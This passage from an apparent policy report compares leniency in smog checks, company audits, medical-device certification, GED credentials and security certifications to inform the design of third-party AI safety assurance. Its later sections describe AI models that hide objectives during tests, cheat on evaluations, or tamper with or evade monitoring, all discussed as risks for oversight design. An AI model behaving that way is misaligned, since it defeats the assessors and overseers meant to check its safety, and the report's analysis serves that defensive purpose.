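Fine-particle pollution also rose, by about 20%, in markets that gained a competitor, but this estimate is much less certain than the one for pass rates. It covers 17 markets, only seven of which gained a competitor, and the effect is no longer statistically significant after two years. The estimate also looks too large. Barahona and colleagues calculate that competition raises vehicle emissions by 31.3% in Santiago, the most competitive market. For that increase to raise total fine-particle pollution by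 20%, vehicles would have to produce about two-thirds of it. The comparison is rough because the calculation uses hydrocarbon readings, but it suggests that the 20% estimate is better evidence that some harm occurred than of how large it was.

The pass-rate result has a weakness too. It becomes smaller and noisier if the analysis doesn't adjust for each station's own long-run trend.

The study found no effect on traffic accidents, even though stations also became more lenient in safety checks. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers notice bad brakes themselves and either fix them later or drive more carefully. Drivers have little reason to respond to exhaust fumes in the same way, because the fumes mostly harm other people.

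The government supervised the stations fairly intensively. Its agents visited each one unannounced about once a week, and the ministry rotated them to stop them from becoming too friendly with the staff. They checked that the machines worked and the premises were clean, and sometimes followed a car through its inspection, but they couldn't directly see whether a station was manipulating its tests. In ten years, the ministry ended three concessions because the holders had issued certificates without inspecting the vehicles.

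### Why New York and California showed less

Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 New York stations from 2007 to 2010. The average pass rate was 93%, and each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by only 0.07 percentage points, or about one extra pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. Hubbard (1998) found that pass rates in California rose from 78.4% to 80.2% when a station shared its nine-digit ZIP code with a competitor.

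Barahona and colleagues think the small American effects are consistent with the large one they found in Chile because most of the harm comes with the first competitor. Chilean pass rates jumped when a market went from one firm to two, and further entrants made little difference. A New York station with no rival within 0.2 miles could easily have several a mile away, so the American studies mostly compare competitive markets with slightly more competitive ones. Hubbard also found that state officials in California failed cars more than twice as often as private stations, which suggests that private stations were already lenient.

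To test the explanation, Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where many stations compete, and found no detectable effect. Their estimate rules out only effects above 3 points, so it can't distinguish an effect as small as New York's from none. The settings also differ in ways besides competition. American stations can earn money by repairing the cars they fail, which gives them some reason to be strict, and New York's electronic test is harder to fake than a tailpipe test. The explanation is probably right about the direction of the effect, but neither American study follows a monopoly station as it gains its first rival.

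The New York study better shows why stations become lenient. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when rivals were nearby. Rivals also had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. The effect was larger for older models, because mechanics could more easily hide their faults by erasing the stored fault codes before the test.

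Competition increased leniency more at New York's new stations than at established ones. The new stations had few customers and, because the price was fixed, could not offer an introductory discount. Newly licensed AI assessors could be in a similar position, so a regulator has reason to check their early work especially closely.

A stricter standard doesn't solve the problem if emissions testing stations control the measurement. Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied a state that tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed, too quickly for legitimate repairs to explain.

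### One inspector per area, or a charge for switching

Barahona and colleagues recommend that Chile give each area to a single inspection operator. Firms would still compete for the contract in a tender, but afterwards drivers would have no other firm to choose. Ireland, Portugal and Spain have such systems. Outside Santiago, where many areas already have only one firm, the researchers estimate that vehicle emissions are 18.6% higher than they would be with single operators everywhere. The current inspections are still much better than none, since abolishing them would leave emissions about 50% above the single-operator level.

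A monopoly could give worse service. The study found no sign that competition made stations cleaner or easier to use, but inspections became 26% shorter after a competitor arrived, from about 25 minutes to 18.5. The shorter inspections could reflect better service or less careful work. If they reflect only better service, a return to monopoly would cost each driver about $3 in time.

The other proposal keeps several stations but assigns each driver to one. Drivers could switch by trading places with someone assigned to the station they want, or by paying a charge. The charge would have to be high enough that stations can't gain many drivers by cheating. Officials told the researchers that limiting drivers' choice might be unconstitutional in Chile unless the government could clearly show a public benefit.

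The case for monopoly is weaker than the paper's original subtitle, *A Case for Smog-Check Monopolies*, implies, because a larger or better-targeted penalty could also keep stations honest in the model. The original abstract described single operators as the only solution. A version that the National Bureau of Economic Research released in 2026, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, drops the subtitle and describes them as "effective in reducing approval rates".

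If the Chilean pattern holds elsewhere, limiting the number of licensed assessors does little good as long as clients can choose among them. Connecticut's cap of five AI assessors would still let clients shop for a lenient one. Assigning clients to assessors would address this problem more directly, and an experiment in Gujarat, India, assigned pollution auditors this way as part of a wider reform.

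### Companies that change auditors

Company audits are a closer match for AI assurance, since the work requires judgement and one client can matter a great deal to an auditor. An auditor who doubts that a company will survive the next year should say so in a "going-concern" warning. The warning can alarm lenders and customers, so a struggling company has a strong reason to look for an auditor who won't give one.

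Early American studies found that companies often changed auditors after an unfavourable opinion but didn't generally get a better one from the new auditor. But companies that change auditors tend to be in worse trouble than those that don't, so the new auditor's opinion should be compared with what the old auditor would have written. Clive Lennox estimated this for British companies in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), and found that they would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about switching. Some companies were therefore shopping successfully for favourable opinions, including by staying with an auditor they expected to be more lenient than a new one.

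This result relies on a statistical estimate of audit opinions that were never issued. Counting how often companies switch auditors can also miss the pressure on them, because an auditor who gives in to a threat of dismissal keeps the client. To help expose such pressure, American rules require a listed company that changes auditors to disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. The old auditor must tell the regulator in writing whether it agrees with the company's account.

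Inspecting auditors seems to have improved audits. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. DeFond and Lennox found in a 2011 study that more than 600 small auditors then left this market, and that they were of lower quality on average than those that stayed. Their former clients became more likely to receive a going-concern warning from the next auditor. So some of the improvement came from driving out weak firms, which didn't require the remaining firms to change.

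Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. The auditors it could inspect gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls than those it couldn't. More warnings don't prove that audits are more accurate, but the inspectable auditors' clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their reported profits.

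The PCAOB's 2025 inspections found significantly fewer audits with insufficient evidence than in 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy. This could be due to better audits, more lenient inspections, or a different choice of audits to inspect.

Auditors miss a lot even when their own work is inspected. Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* cites an Association of Certified Fraud Examiners figure that auditors uncover only 3% of corporate frauds. The accounting firm BDO gave the car-parts supplier First Brands a clean opinion six months before the company collapsed in September 2025. First Brands' financing had masked more than $10 billion of debt. BDO defends its audit and says it didn't know about the hidden financing. Managers who commit fraud work hard to deceive the auditor, and better incentives for auditors would help only with the faults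 an auditor can find.

### Medical devices in Europe

Medical device regulation is the nearest precedent for the EU's AI rules, which use the same kind of private assessor. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body. They can choose a body in any EU country, they pay its fees, and its certificate lets them sell throughout the EU. A manufacturer that expects trouble from a strict body at home can therefore apply to one abroad.

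In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant to test whether a manufacturer could find a lenient assessor. The implant's design had flaws similar to those of a metal hip that had been recalled for harming patients. The reporters found notified bodies that were prepared to approve it, but they chose which bodies to approach, so their investigation doesn't show how common such leniency was.

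The best-known failure is less clearly a case of a company shopping for a lenient assessor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while it held a certificate from the German body TÜV Rheinland. The company hid the silicone from the auditors, who announced their visits in advance. TÜV Rheinland says it was a victim of the fraud, and French courts have reached conflicting decisions about its liability. Unannounced visits might have exposed the fraud whether or not the company could choose its assessor.

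The EU responded with unannounced factory audits and tougher checks on the notified bodies. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices also made it harder for manufacturers to shop around among these bodies. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. The stricter system had too few approved bodies for the devices awaiting assessment, and the EU had to postpone its deadlines for many older devices to 2027 and 2028.

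The AI Act contains some of the same protections. A provider that applies to a notified body must declare that it hasn't filed the same application with another one, and the bodies must tell each other when they refuse an approval. These rules would catch a developer that fails with one assessor and then tries the next, but not one that asks around informally and applies only to the most lenient.

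### The allegations against Delve

Large customers often require a software company to have a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls, before they will buy from it. Many customers check only that the report exists. In effect, the buyers, rather than a regulator, accept weak and rigorous audits equally.

Delve, an American startup, promises that its software will get companies through this process in days instead of weeks or months. On 18 March 2026, an anonymous author on the newsletter site Substack accused it of fraud. The author's main allegations, according to Sherry's article *The Delve Scandal* in the business magazine *Inc.*, were that Delve invented evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place and relied on "certification mills" in India to approve the results without proper checks. The author also compared leaked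 reports for different companies and pointed to identical wording about how well a security procedure worked.

Delve denies wrongdoing. On 20 March, it replied that reports overlap because companies adopt the same standard controls, and that its templates are only starting points for customers to revise. It said customers can choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms, which rival platforms also use. Delve also says it issues no reports and that the auditors are responsible for the final opinions, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). On 3 April, its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, a move one founder described as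 "parting ways".

Neither Sherry nor The Tech reports a finding by a court or regulator, and some people have suggested that the anonymous author has ties to a competitor. Several clients still reacted quickly. The dictation company Wispr Flow said an internal audit had found gaps between its policies and practice, and it hired a rival of Delve. Bland, which makes AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to check its materials as a precaution.

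Whether or not the allegations are true, the case illustrates an arrangement that could encourage leniency. An auditor in a platform's network depends on the platform for clients, and a platform that advertises speed has little reason to send them to a slow auditor. The case is not evidence that clients seek out lenient auditors, since these clients may have believed they were buying genuine checks.

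The accounting profession has its own form of back-check. According to the *Peer Review Summary* (2025) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), firms enrolled in its programme must have another firm review their work once every three years. That is a long gap if an auditor can produce reports in days, because it could issue many between reviews. The AICPA has also told reviewers to look for particular risks in SOC 2 work as firms do more of it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

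### When the clients are AI developers

AI assessors would depend more on each client than vehicle inspectors do, because they would have far fewer. The average New York station tested about 600 cars a year, so losing one angry driver hardly affected its income. An AI assessor with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its revenue if one left. A developer could also interview several assessors about their methods to find out which are lenient, and choose one before any had failed it.

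Having few clients also makes leniency harder to detect statistically. If competition raised the pass rate for AI audits from 90% to 95%, as it did for Chile's smog checks, a regulator would need about 430 audits from before the change and 430 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 audits a year, that would take more than 40 years. With so few audits, though, the regulator could have someone repeat a large share of them in depth, which no government could do with millions of cars.

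Those repeat assessments will be harder to interpret than a second smog test. An inspector can measure a car's exhaust again with the same machine, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Even one team's result can depend on a judgement call. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended on how cheating was counted. If a repeat assessment differs from the original, the regulator needs detailed records of the tests and judgement calls to tell leniency from an honest difference of method.

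Relying on a single assessor is also riskier for AI than for smog checks, because AI assessment has no agreed method. Chile can award a smog-check contract to the lowest bidder that meets a technical minimum because the inspection is standardised. An AI contract awarded that way could go to the bidder that planned the fewest tests, and there would be no other assessor to notice a danger the winner missed. Assigning each developer to one of several assessors would keep some variety of methods without letting developers pick the easiest assessor.

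The results on brakes and exhaust suggest that lenient assessment would do the most damage where developers have little reason of their own to fix a problem. A developer has reason to fix a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers even after an assessor has passed it, but less reason to fix a model that could help a stranger make a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on people who aren't its customers.

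## School and job credentials accepted as equivalents

American high schools can show what happens when the law accepts an easier test alongside a harder one, unlike the Chilean and American studies of drivers, who all had to pass the same official test. By 1974, every state let people who had left school early earn a certificate by passing the General Educational Development test, or GED, and treated that certificate as equivalent to a high-school diploma.

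The GED is a case of equal acceptance, unlike two trends that people often group with it. One is schools giving higher grades for the same work, which resembles lenient assessment. The other is employers requiring degrees for jobs that once didn't need them, which means they want more than the old credentials provide.

### Seven hours or four years

The American Council on Education introduced the GED in 1942 for veterans who had gone to war before finishing school. From 2002 until its revision in 2014, the test had five papers and took about seven hours. Almost 500,000 people passed in 2008, when GEDs made up 12% of all high-school credentials, according to *The GED* (Heckman, Humphries and Mader, 2010). Candidates who prepare for it typically study for about 30 hours, while one year of high school includes more than 1,000 hours of class.

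The GED is still much harder to get than Birch's signed statement. The test's operators estimated that only 60% of graduating seniors could pass at the first attempt under the pass marks set in 2002. Among people who never went to college, GED holders have nearly the same cognitive ability as diploma holders. The two groups differ in traits such as persistence and reliability, which four years of attendance partly measures but a seven-hour exam can't. The GED is therefore fairly rigorous evidence of academic skill but weak evidence of persistence.

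### Three changes to the GED

In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Heckman, Humphries and colleagues (2008) studied three policy changes to see whether the GED leads students who would otherwise have graduated to drop out.

California was the last state to recognise the GED for civilians. From 1974, civilians who passed received a certificate that the law "deemed to be a high school diploma" for state and local government jobs. Between 1971–73 and 1975–77, California's graduation rate fell from 77.9% to 73.0%, a drop 3.1 percentage points larger than in the rest of the country, where the rate fell from 75.5% to 73.7%.

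Crowding out would produce this pattern. But the comparison involves only one state, so its result would also reflect anything else that affected Californian schools around 1974. Families moving in or out of the state could also distort the graduation rate, which divides diplomas by the number of 14-year-olds four years earlier.

In 1997, the GED's operators imposed a minimum passing standard on every state. Five states, including Texas, had until then passed candidates who either scored at least 40 on every paper or averaged 45. The new rule required both. Pass rates fell by 7.4 percentage points in those five states and by 1.3 percentage points in the 19 states that already met the standard. Earlier studies had compared states with strict and lenient GED rules, but a state might relax its rules because many students are already dropping out. The 1997 change avoids that problem because the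 states didn't choose it.

The annual dropout rate for grades 10 to 12 then fell by 1.3 percentage points more in the five states than in the 19. Most of the change came from the final year of school, when the rate fell from 8.8% to 5.2% in the five states and from 9.5% to 9.1% in the others. Younger students, most of whom were not allowed to take the GED, showed no clear difference. A general improvement in the five states' schools would probably have affected these students too.

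The overall estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 2.5 points, though the final-year estimate is more certain. Heckman and colleagues also weight states by their teenage population, so Texas dominates the result. The result still fits the worked model, in which a developer cares more about its chance of passing than about the fee. The GED cost $100 at most, and a modest fall in the chance of passing seems to have kept some students in school.

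From 2001, Oregon let districts offer GED preparation inside high schools, in a programme meant for students likely to drop out. The GED itself had already been available in the state for decades. After a district introduced the programme in all its schools, the share of students who earned a diploma fell by 3.0% to 4.2%, depending on the grade from which the researchers tracked them. GED certification rose by only 1.7%, so around half of the students who gave up the diploma seem to have ended up with neither credential.

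Districts that offered the programme only outside regular high schools, such as in community colleges, saw no such fall, probably because students found the GED easier to learn about and more respectable when their own school offered it. Schools may also have had their own motives, since a district could count these students for funding while removing disruptive ones from the classroom. Districts chose whether to take part, and although those that did looked similar to the others beforehand, they might have expected more dropouts.

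The Oregon result suggests that how officials present an option can matter even if its legal value stays the same. If an AI regulator published a ready-made form for whichever accepted evidence is easiest to produce, it could shift developers towards that evidence without changing the law.

Heckman and colleagues recommend closing the GED to school-age students, which would leave it open to adults who might otherwise have no credential. Most states once required candidates to be at least 20. They began to drop such limits in the early 1970s, and the average candidate's age fell from 29 in 1970 to 25 in 1973. An AI law could similarly let only small or new developers rely on the cheapest evidence. That would be simpler than ranking every kind of evidence, though large developers might try to apply through small subsidiaries.

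### What employers make of the GED

In a 2002 poll, 96% of American employers and training programmes said they accepted applicants with a GED for jobs that required a diploma. But employers don't pay the two groups the same. In their review, Heckman and colleagues report these differences in hourly pay, compared with dropouts who have no credential, after adjusting for scores on a test of academic ability:

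| Highest credential | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GED | 1% less | 1.7% more |
| High-school diploma | 3.6% more | 10.6% more |

So GED holders fare worse in the job market than diploma holders, although the law treats the two credentials as equal. It is less clear whether employers discount the certificate itself or the people who hold it. GED holders tend to leave jobs early, so an employer that gave the GED full credit when hiring could still end up paying them less. Huang (2020), in *Equivalent Pathways?*, found that over half of GED holders had early careers with interruptions and long periods of inactivity, which fits either explanation.

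Some research finds that the certificate does raise earnings. John Tyler, Richard Murnane and John Willett compared dropouts who had the same GED scores but lived in states with different pass marks. Among young white dropouts near the pass mark, they found that the certificate raised annual earnings by 10% to 19%. In *Wiseguys or Wise Guys?*, an experiment registered by Heller and Singla (2025), about 1,000 hiring managers rate résumés with randomly assigned credentials, which could help settle the matter.

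The discount may also be out of date. Most of the evidence comes from people who took the GED between the 1980s and the 2000s, and the test became harder in 2014. In *High School Equivalency Credentialing and Post-Secondary Success*, Heller (2025) examined 102,000 people who took at least part of the test between 2014 and 2023. The recent graduates stayed in college and finished it at higher rates than earlier ones, although Heller's estimates of whether the certificate itself helped are inconclusive. Since 2016, high scorers have earned a "College Ready" designation, which lets colleges distinguish between certificates with the same legal status.

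If employers discount the GED, students have a reason to finish school, and the worked model predicts less crowding out. Students still left, and in a national survey 40.5% of dropouts said they had "thought it would be easier to get a GED", the second most common reason after missing too many school days. A 17-year-old who hears from the state, the testing service and perhaps a school counsellor that the credentials are equivalent may not know that employers disagree. A market discount can prevent crowding out only if the person choosing the evidence knows about it. AI developers are probably better informed, because their sales teams hear what large customers ask for.

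Official statistics made the shift harder to see because they counted GED holders as graduates. By that measure, the American dropout rate fell steadily from the late 1960s. With GED holders counted as dropouts, the rate reached a low in the early 1970s and then rose, and the graduation rate of African-American men was no higher in 2000 than in 1960. An AI regulator that published only the share of developers in compliance could similarly miss weak evidence crowding out rigorous evidence. It would need to publish separate figures for each kind of evidence.

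### Grades that rise without learning

A school may inflate its grades even though it wants employers to trust them. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2007) explains this by assuming that employers can't tell whether a school gives many high grades because it has many good students or because its standards are easy.

In a simplified version, a school has 100 students. In a strong year 60 of them are good, and in an ordinary year 40 are. Both kinds of year are equally common. Good students are worth 2 to an employer and the others 1. Employers see everyone's grades but don't know which kind of year it is, and they pay each student their expected worth.

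If the school gives As only to good students and employers trust its grades, the class earns 160 in a strong year and 140 in an ordinary one. But the school could also give 60 As in an ordinary year, and its students would earn 160. Employers eventually expect this. On average, only 50 of the 60 A students are good, so employers pay each one about 1.83, and the class earns 150 every year.

That is the same average as under honest grading, so the school gains nothing. But it can't easily stop, because honest grades in an ordinary year would cut the class's earnings from 150 to 140. In the full model, grade inflation hurts the school, because employers put some students in the wrong jobs. Chan and colleagues also find that inflation at one school makes it easier for another to inflate, so the practice can spread.

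Employers limit the damage by paying less for an A. If the law fixed pay at 2 for every A, the school could raise the total to 200 by giving everybody an A. A fixed legal benefit for passing an AI assessment creates the same temptation to pass everyone, and back-checks have to limit the damage there, as employers' scepticism does here.

Pu, Abel and Carpenter tested that scepticism in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*. They showed hiring managers job candidates' letter grades on maths tests and asked them to offer wages that matched each candidate's likely ability. The managers gave grades less weight when the grading scheme was coarser, even though the candidates had performed just as well. A pass/fail result is about as coarse as a grade can be, so AI customers may give a pass little weight.

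*Is the Sky Falling?* (2013) used four national samples and found that in the decades after 1972, American grades rose in high schools but fell at four-year colleges. An article on the economics site VoxEU argues that grade inflation can also have a benefit, because schools that are free to inflate grades have more reason to invest in teaching, and employers can end up better off overall. That argument depends on the people who read the grades rewarding quality, which doesn't happen under a law that treats every pass alike.

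### Employers that ask for more

Employers can also respond by asking for a higher credential. In *Upskilling*, Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020) used a large database of online job postings to show that employers asked for more education and experience during the Great Recession, especially in states and occupations where the number of available workers had grown most. The pattern held within the same job title at the same firm, so a change in which firms were hiring can't explain it.

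To check whether employers had raised requirements because the work itself had changed, the researchers looked at troop withdrawals from Iraq and Afghanistan, which added job seekers in particular places and occupations for reasons unrelated to local employers. Requirements rose there too. In a 2015 draft, Modestino and colleagues estimated that the growth in job seekers explained roughly 30% of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010.

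In this study, employers became choosier because more people of every kind wanted work. The usual explanation is that they demand more because so many people hold the old credential. The study is good evidence that private employers raise their standards when they have more applicants to choose from, and weaker evidence that they do so because a credential no longer helps them tell applicants apart.

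If several developers offered similar models, AI customers could become choosier in the same way, for example by asking for an audit with internal access instead of accepting any certificate. They would have much less bargaining power if only one developer sold what they needed. A regulator bound by an acceptance rule can't raise its requirements until someone changes the rule.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

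Students who stay in school may learn something. Diploma holders earn more than dropouts even after adjusting for ability before high school, which suggests that schooling itself has some value. Testing an AI system doesn't improve it in that way. If auditors discover that a model can help someone build a weapon and the developer changes nothing, the model is as dangerous as before the audit.

A student who switches from the diploma to the GED loses years of teaching. When a developer switches from an audit to a signed statement, the public loses information and any fixes the audit would have prompted. The GED studies are useful evidence of how people choose between credentials, but their estimates of lost graduates can't be used to estimate the amount of harm from AI.

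Students who take the easier route bear much of the loss themselves through lower wages, so better information about employers might persuade them to stay in school. A developer may know how little its weak evidence proves and still prefer to file it, because other people bear much of the risk.

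## Grading the evidence and checking the assessors

If a certificate stated what kind of evidence supported it, customers and courts could tell a signed statement from a long audit, much as colleges can now tell a high GED score from a minimum passing score. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. They want every audit report to state its level and any risks or information the auditor left out.

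### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Time and access | A finding it could support | What it would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks on one system; queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only expert prompting brings out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
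| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and safety-related messages, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
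| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor relies on direct evidence but assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. Only the top two levels address deliberate deception.

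Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer, defined as one whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but hoped that heavy investment might make them possible by early and late 2027, respectively. Either would cost several million dollars a year. For now, a law could reward companies for moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2, but neither level would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive its auditor.

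### Tiers based on results

An AAL describes how thorough an audit was, so an AAL-2 audit can conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. The tiered certification that Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose would also grade what the system achieves. Its lowest tier would use evidence that many responsible developers already have, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good results in real use, including benefits to the people affected. The proposal doesn't set the number of tiers or the thresholds between them.

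Papakonstantinou and colleagues base their proposal partly on LEED, a rating system for green buildings with four levels of certification. A building collects points in areas such as energy, water and materials, so a strong score in one area can make up for a weak score in another. The same approach could cause problems for AI, because a medical assistant with good patient outcomes and a brief safety check might outrank a thoroughly audited system with no outcome data. The proposal also includes a minimum standard on risk beneath the tiers, which would limit this problem, though how much depends on how demanding the minimum is.

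Outcome evidence from months of real use is more likely than an audit to expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But it reveals little about rare catastrophes, so a regulator worried about those would learn more from an AAL.

### Seven levels in the Common Criteria

Computer security has had graded labels for decades. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and smartcards, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. They range from EAL1, which requires basic functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a mathematically verified design. The vendor chooses and pays a licensed laboratory, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work.

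Vendors mostly certify their products near the middle of the scale. According to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), there were 1,619 certified products at the end of 2021, and the most common level was EAL4+, which is EAL4 with some requirements from higher levels. Anderson (2020) reports in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of a security textbook, that only 85 of 1,472 certified products, about 6%, were at EAL6 or above in 2020.

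Buyers asking only for a minimum would produce this pattern, but nobody seems to have directly measured what they asked for. The legal benefit of a higher level also stopped at about the same point. NIAP's *Announcements*, a page the American scheme's operator had online in 2009, states that the United States recognised foreign certificates only for EAL1 to EAL4, so a vendor with a foreign EAL5 certificate could expect no extra recognition there. But EAL4 is also roughly the highest level a vendor can reach without redesigning an existing product, so the jump in cost could explain the pattern by itself.

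American government networks that carried sensitive information had to use evaluated products, but this did not make vendors enthusiastic about evaluation. Symantec's director of product certification said "We're just going through the motions" in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). A year earlier, the Government Accountability Office had criticised NIAP for providing no metrics or evidence that evaluation improved security, according to FCW's *GAO* (2006).

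*sec-certs* (2023), a study that matched certificates to a public vulnerability database, notes that researchers have found critical flaws even in products certified at high levels. That doesn't show the levels are useless, since products certified at lower levels might have had more.

A level can also mislead because it applies only to what the vendor asked the laboratory to examine. In *SoK*, a review of what goes wrong in these evaluations, Patel (2026) points out that a product can be certified even if its most-used features weren't evaluated. Testing also tends to be less thorough where it is harder to do, but the certificate looks the same either way. For example, a laboratory can easily test how a device answers an incoming connection, but may struggle to make the device start one. Patel's account is qualitative and draws partly on experience at one laboratory, so it can't show how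 common these problems are.

The American scheme has since dropped the levels. Every product in a category must now match the same list of requirements exactly. Buyers can compare two firewalls more easily, but a vendor gets no official credit for exceeding the list. Anderson adds that most customers can't tell a certificate based on one of these shared lists from an older EAL4+ evaluation.

When a vendor fixes a security flaw in certified software, customers who install the fix are no longer running the certified version. AI developers would likewise have to choose between fixing a flaw and keeping their certificate if certificates lapsed after any change, so the rules would need a quick way to approve safety fixes.

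### Why a label may change little

A label shows how thorough an assessment was supposed to be, but not whether the assessor reported the results honestly. In the opening example, half of all systems were unsafe, a rigorous check passed 10% of those, and 9% of certified systems were unsafe. If the assessor runs the same check but also certifies half of the unsafe systems that fail it, the label is still "rigorous", but the share of certified systems that are unsafe rises to 35%, not far below the 44% for the weak check.

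Common Criteria certificates seem to have had this problem, judging by Anderson's expert impressions rather than measurements. He thought that German evaluations were almost impossibly hard and that Spain and Hungary let their laboratories go easy on vendors. An evaluation in Germany cost perhaps three times as much as one in Hungary. Anderson says nobody inside the system could publicly admit that standards differed without causing a diplomatic incident.

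Even an accurate label affects which level a developer chooses only if somebody rewards the higher one. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that AAL-2 costs at least $400,000 to $700,000 more than AAL-1. It is also more likely to uncover something embarrassing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that a label is "commercially weak" unless it affects decisions in areas like procurement and insurance.

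They point to SOC 2, which large customers made almost compulsory without any law. But many of those customers check only that a report exists, so their demand leads more companies to buy audits without making the audits better. A purchasing rule would have to name a level of assurance, as Brundage and colleagues suggest governments do when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence.

A cheap voluntary label can even become a sign of lower quality. Anderson describes Ben Edelman's study of websites certified by Trust-e, which found that they were more likely than other sites to try to load malware onto visitors' computers. Certification was cheap and easy to get, so weaker companies bought it to look respectable, while well-known brands didn't bother. If AAL-1 became as easy to get, the most careful developers might skip it too.

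### Checking the assessors

Accreditation is meant to keep incompetent assessors out. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. Experts without accreditation could still do limited technical jobs. But a competent assessor can still be lenient, and accreditation discourages that only if somebody is willing to take it away. Under ITSEC, the European forerunner of the Common Criteria, a laboratory that cut corners could in theory lose its licence, but according to Anderson this never happened.

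Publishing auditors' track records would let outsiders notice leniency. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker of each developer's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. They also want research on whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Without that research, nobody knows how much disagreement to expect between honest auditors.

Waiting for disasters would be a poor way to build an assessor's track record. Suppose a lenient assessor approves ten systems a year, and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident. After ten years, there is still a 37% chance that none of them has caused one.

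Repeat audits are faster. If an assessor does 20 audits and overlooks a serious fault in four of them, a second assessor who repeats five at random has a 72% chance of picking at least one of the four. If the second assessor notices such a fault only half the time, the chance of catching one falls to 43%, but repeating ten audits instead of five raises it to 69%. The second assessor needs the same access as the first, and the first shouldn't know in advance which audits will be repeated. Pollution regulators in Gujarat have used repeat audits, called back-checks, which cost far less than repeating a $1 million audit would.

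Someone has to order the repeat assessments and act on the results. Brundage and colleagues propose an AI counterpart to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator whose inspections seem to have improved company audits. The new body would be a non-profit, so it could pay staff more than the government does, but the government would have final approval of its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious violations with fines or loss of accreditation.

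An overseer can also become too close to the industry. Anderson argues that the Federal Aviation Administration came to see its role as supporting Boeing and let the company's engineers take over much of the safety certification before the 737 MAX crashes. The NAIC retracted its study of private ratings after insurers objected, which shows that industry pressure can affect the evidence an overseer publishes. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues want funding from several sources and significant board representation from outside both AI and auditing. They also want more than one government to have a say in appointing and removing board members.

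Such a body needs legislation, which could take years. They suggest that, until then, AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists pay for independent reviews of audit quality. These reviews could start sooner, but reviewers who depend on AI companies' money would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors they review.

### Claims that nobody can verify yet

All of this assumes that a good assessor could find out whether a safety claim is true. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nobody can do this for some claims. Behavioural tests, which examine only what a model does, can show that it is biased or has a dangerous ability, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hid one during every test would produce the same results as a model without one. If so, accrediting assessors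 or repeating their tests would not help, since every honest assessor would reach the same unsupported conclusion.

The argument holds for a model that hides its objective perfectly. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective and every other model passes the test. If models with a hidden objective always pass too, a pass leaves the risk at 10%. But if they fail 80% of the time, a pass cuts the risk to about 2%. So behavioural tests can be useful evidence without being proof. However, assessors can't tell from the results which case applies, and the second becomes less safe to assume as models get better at recognising tests.

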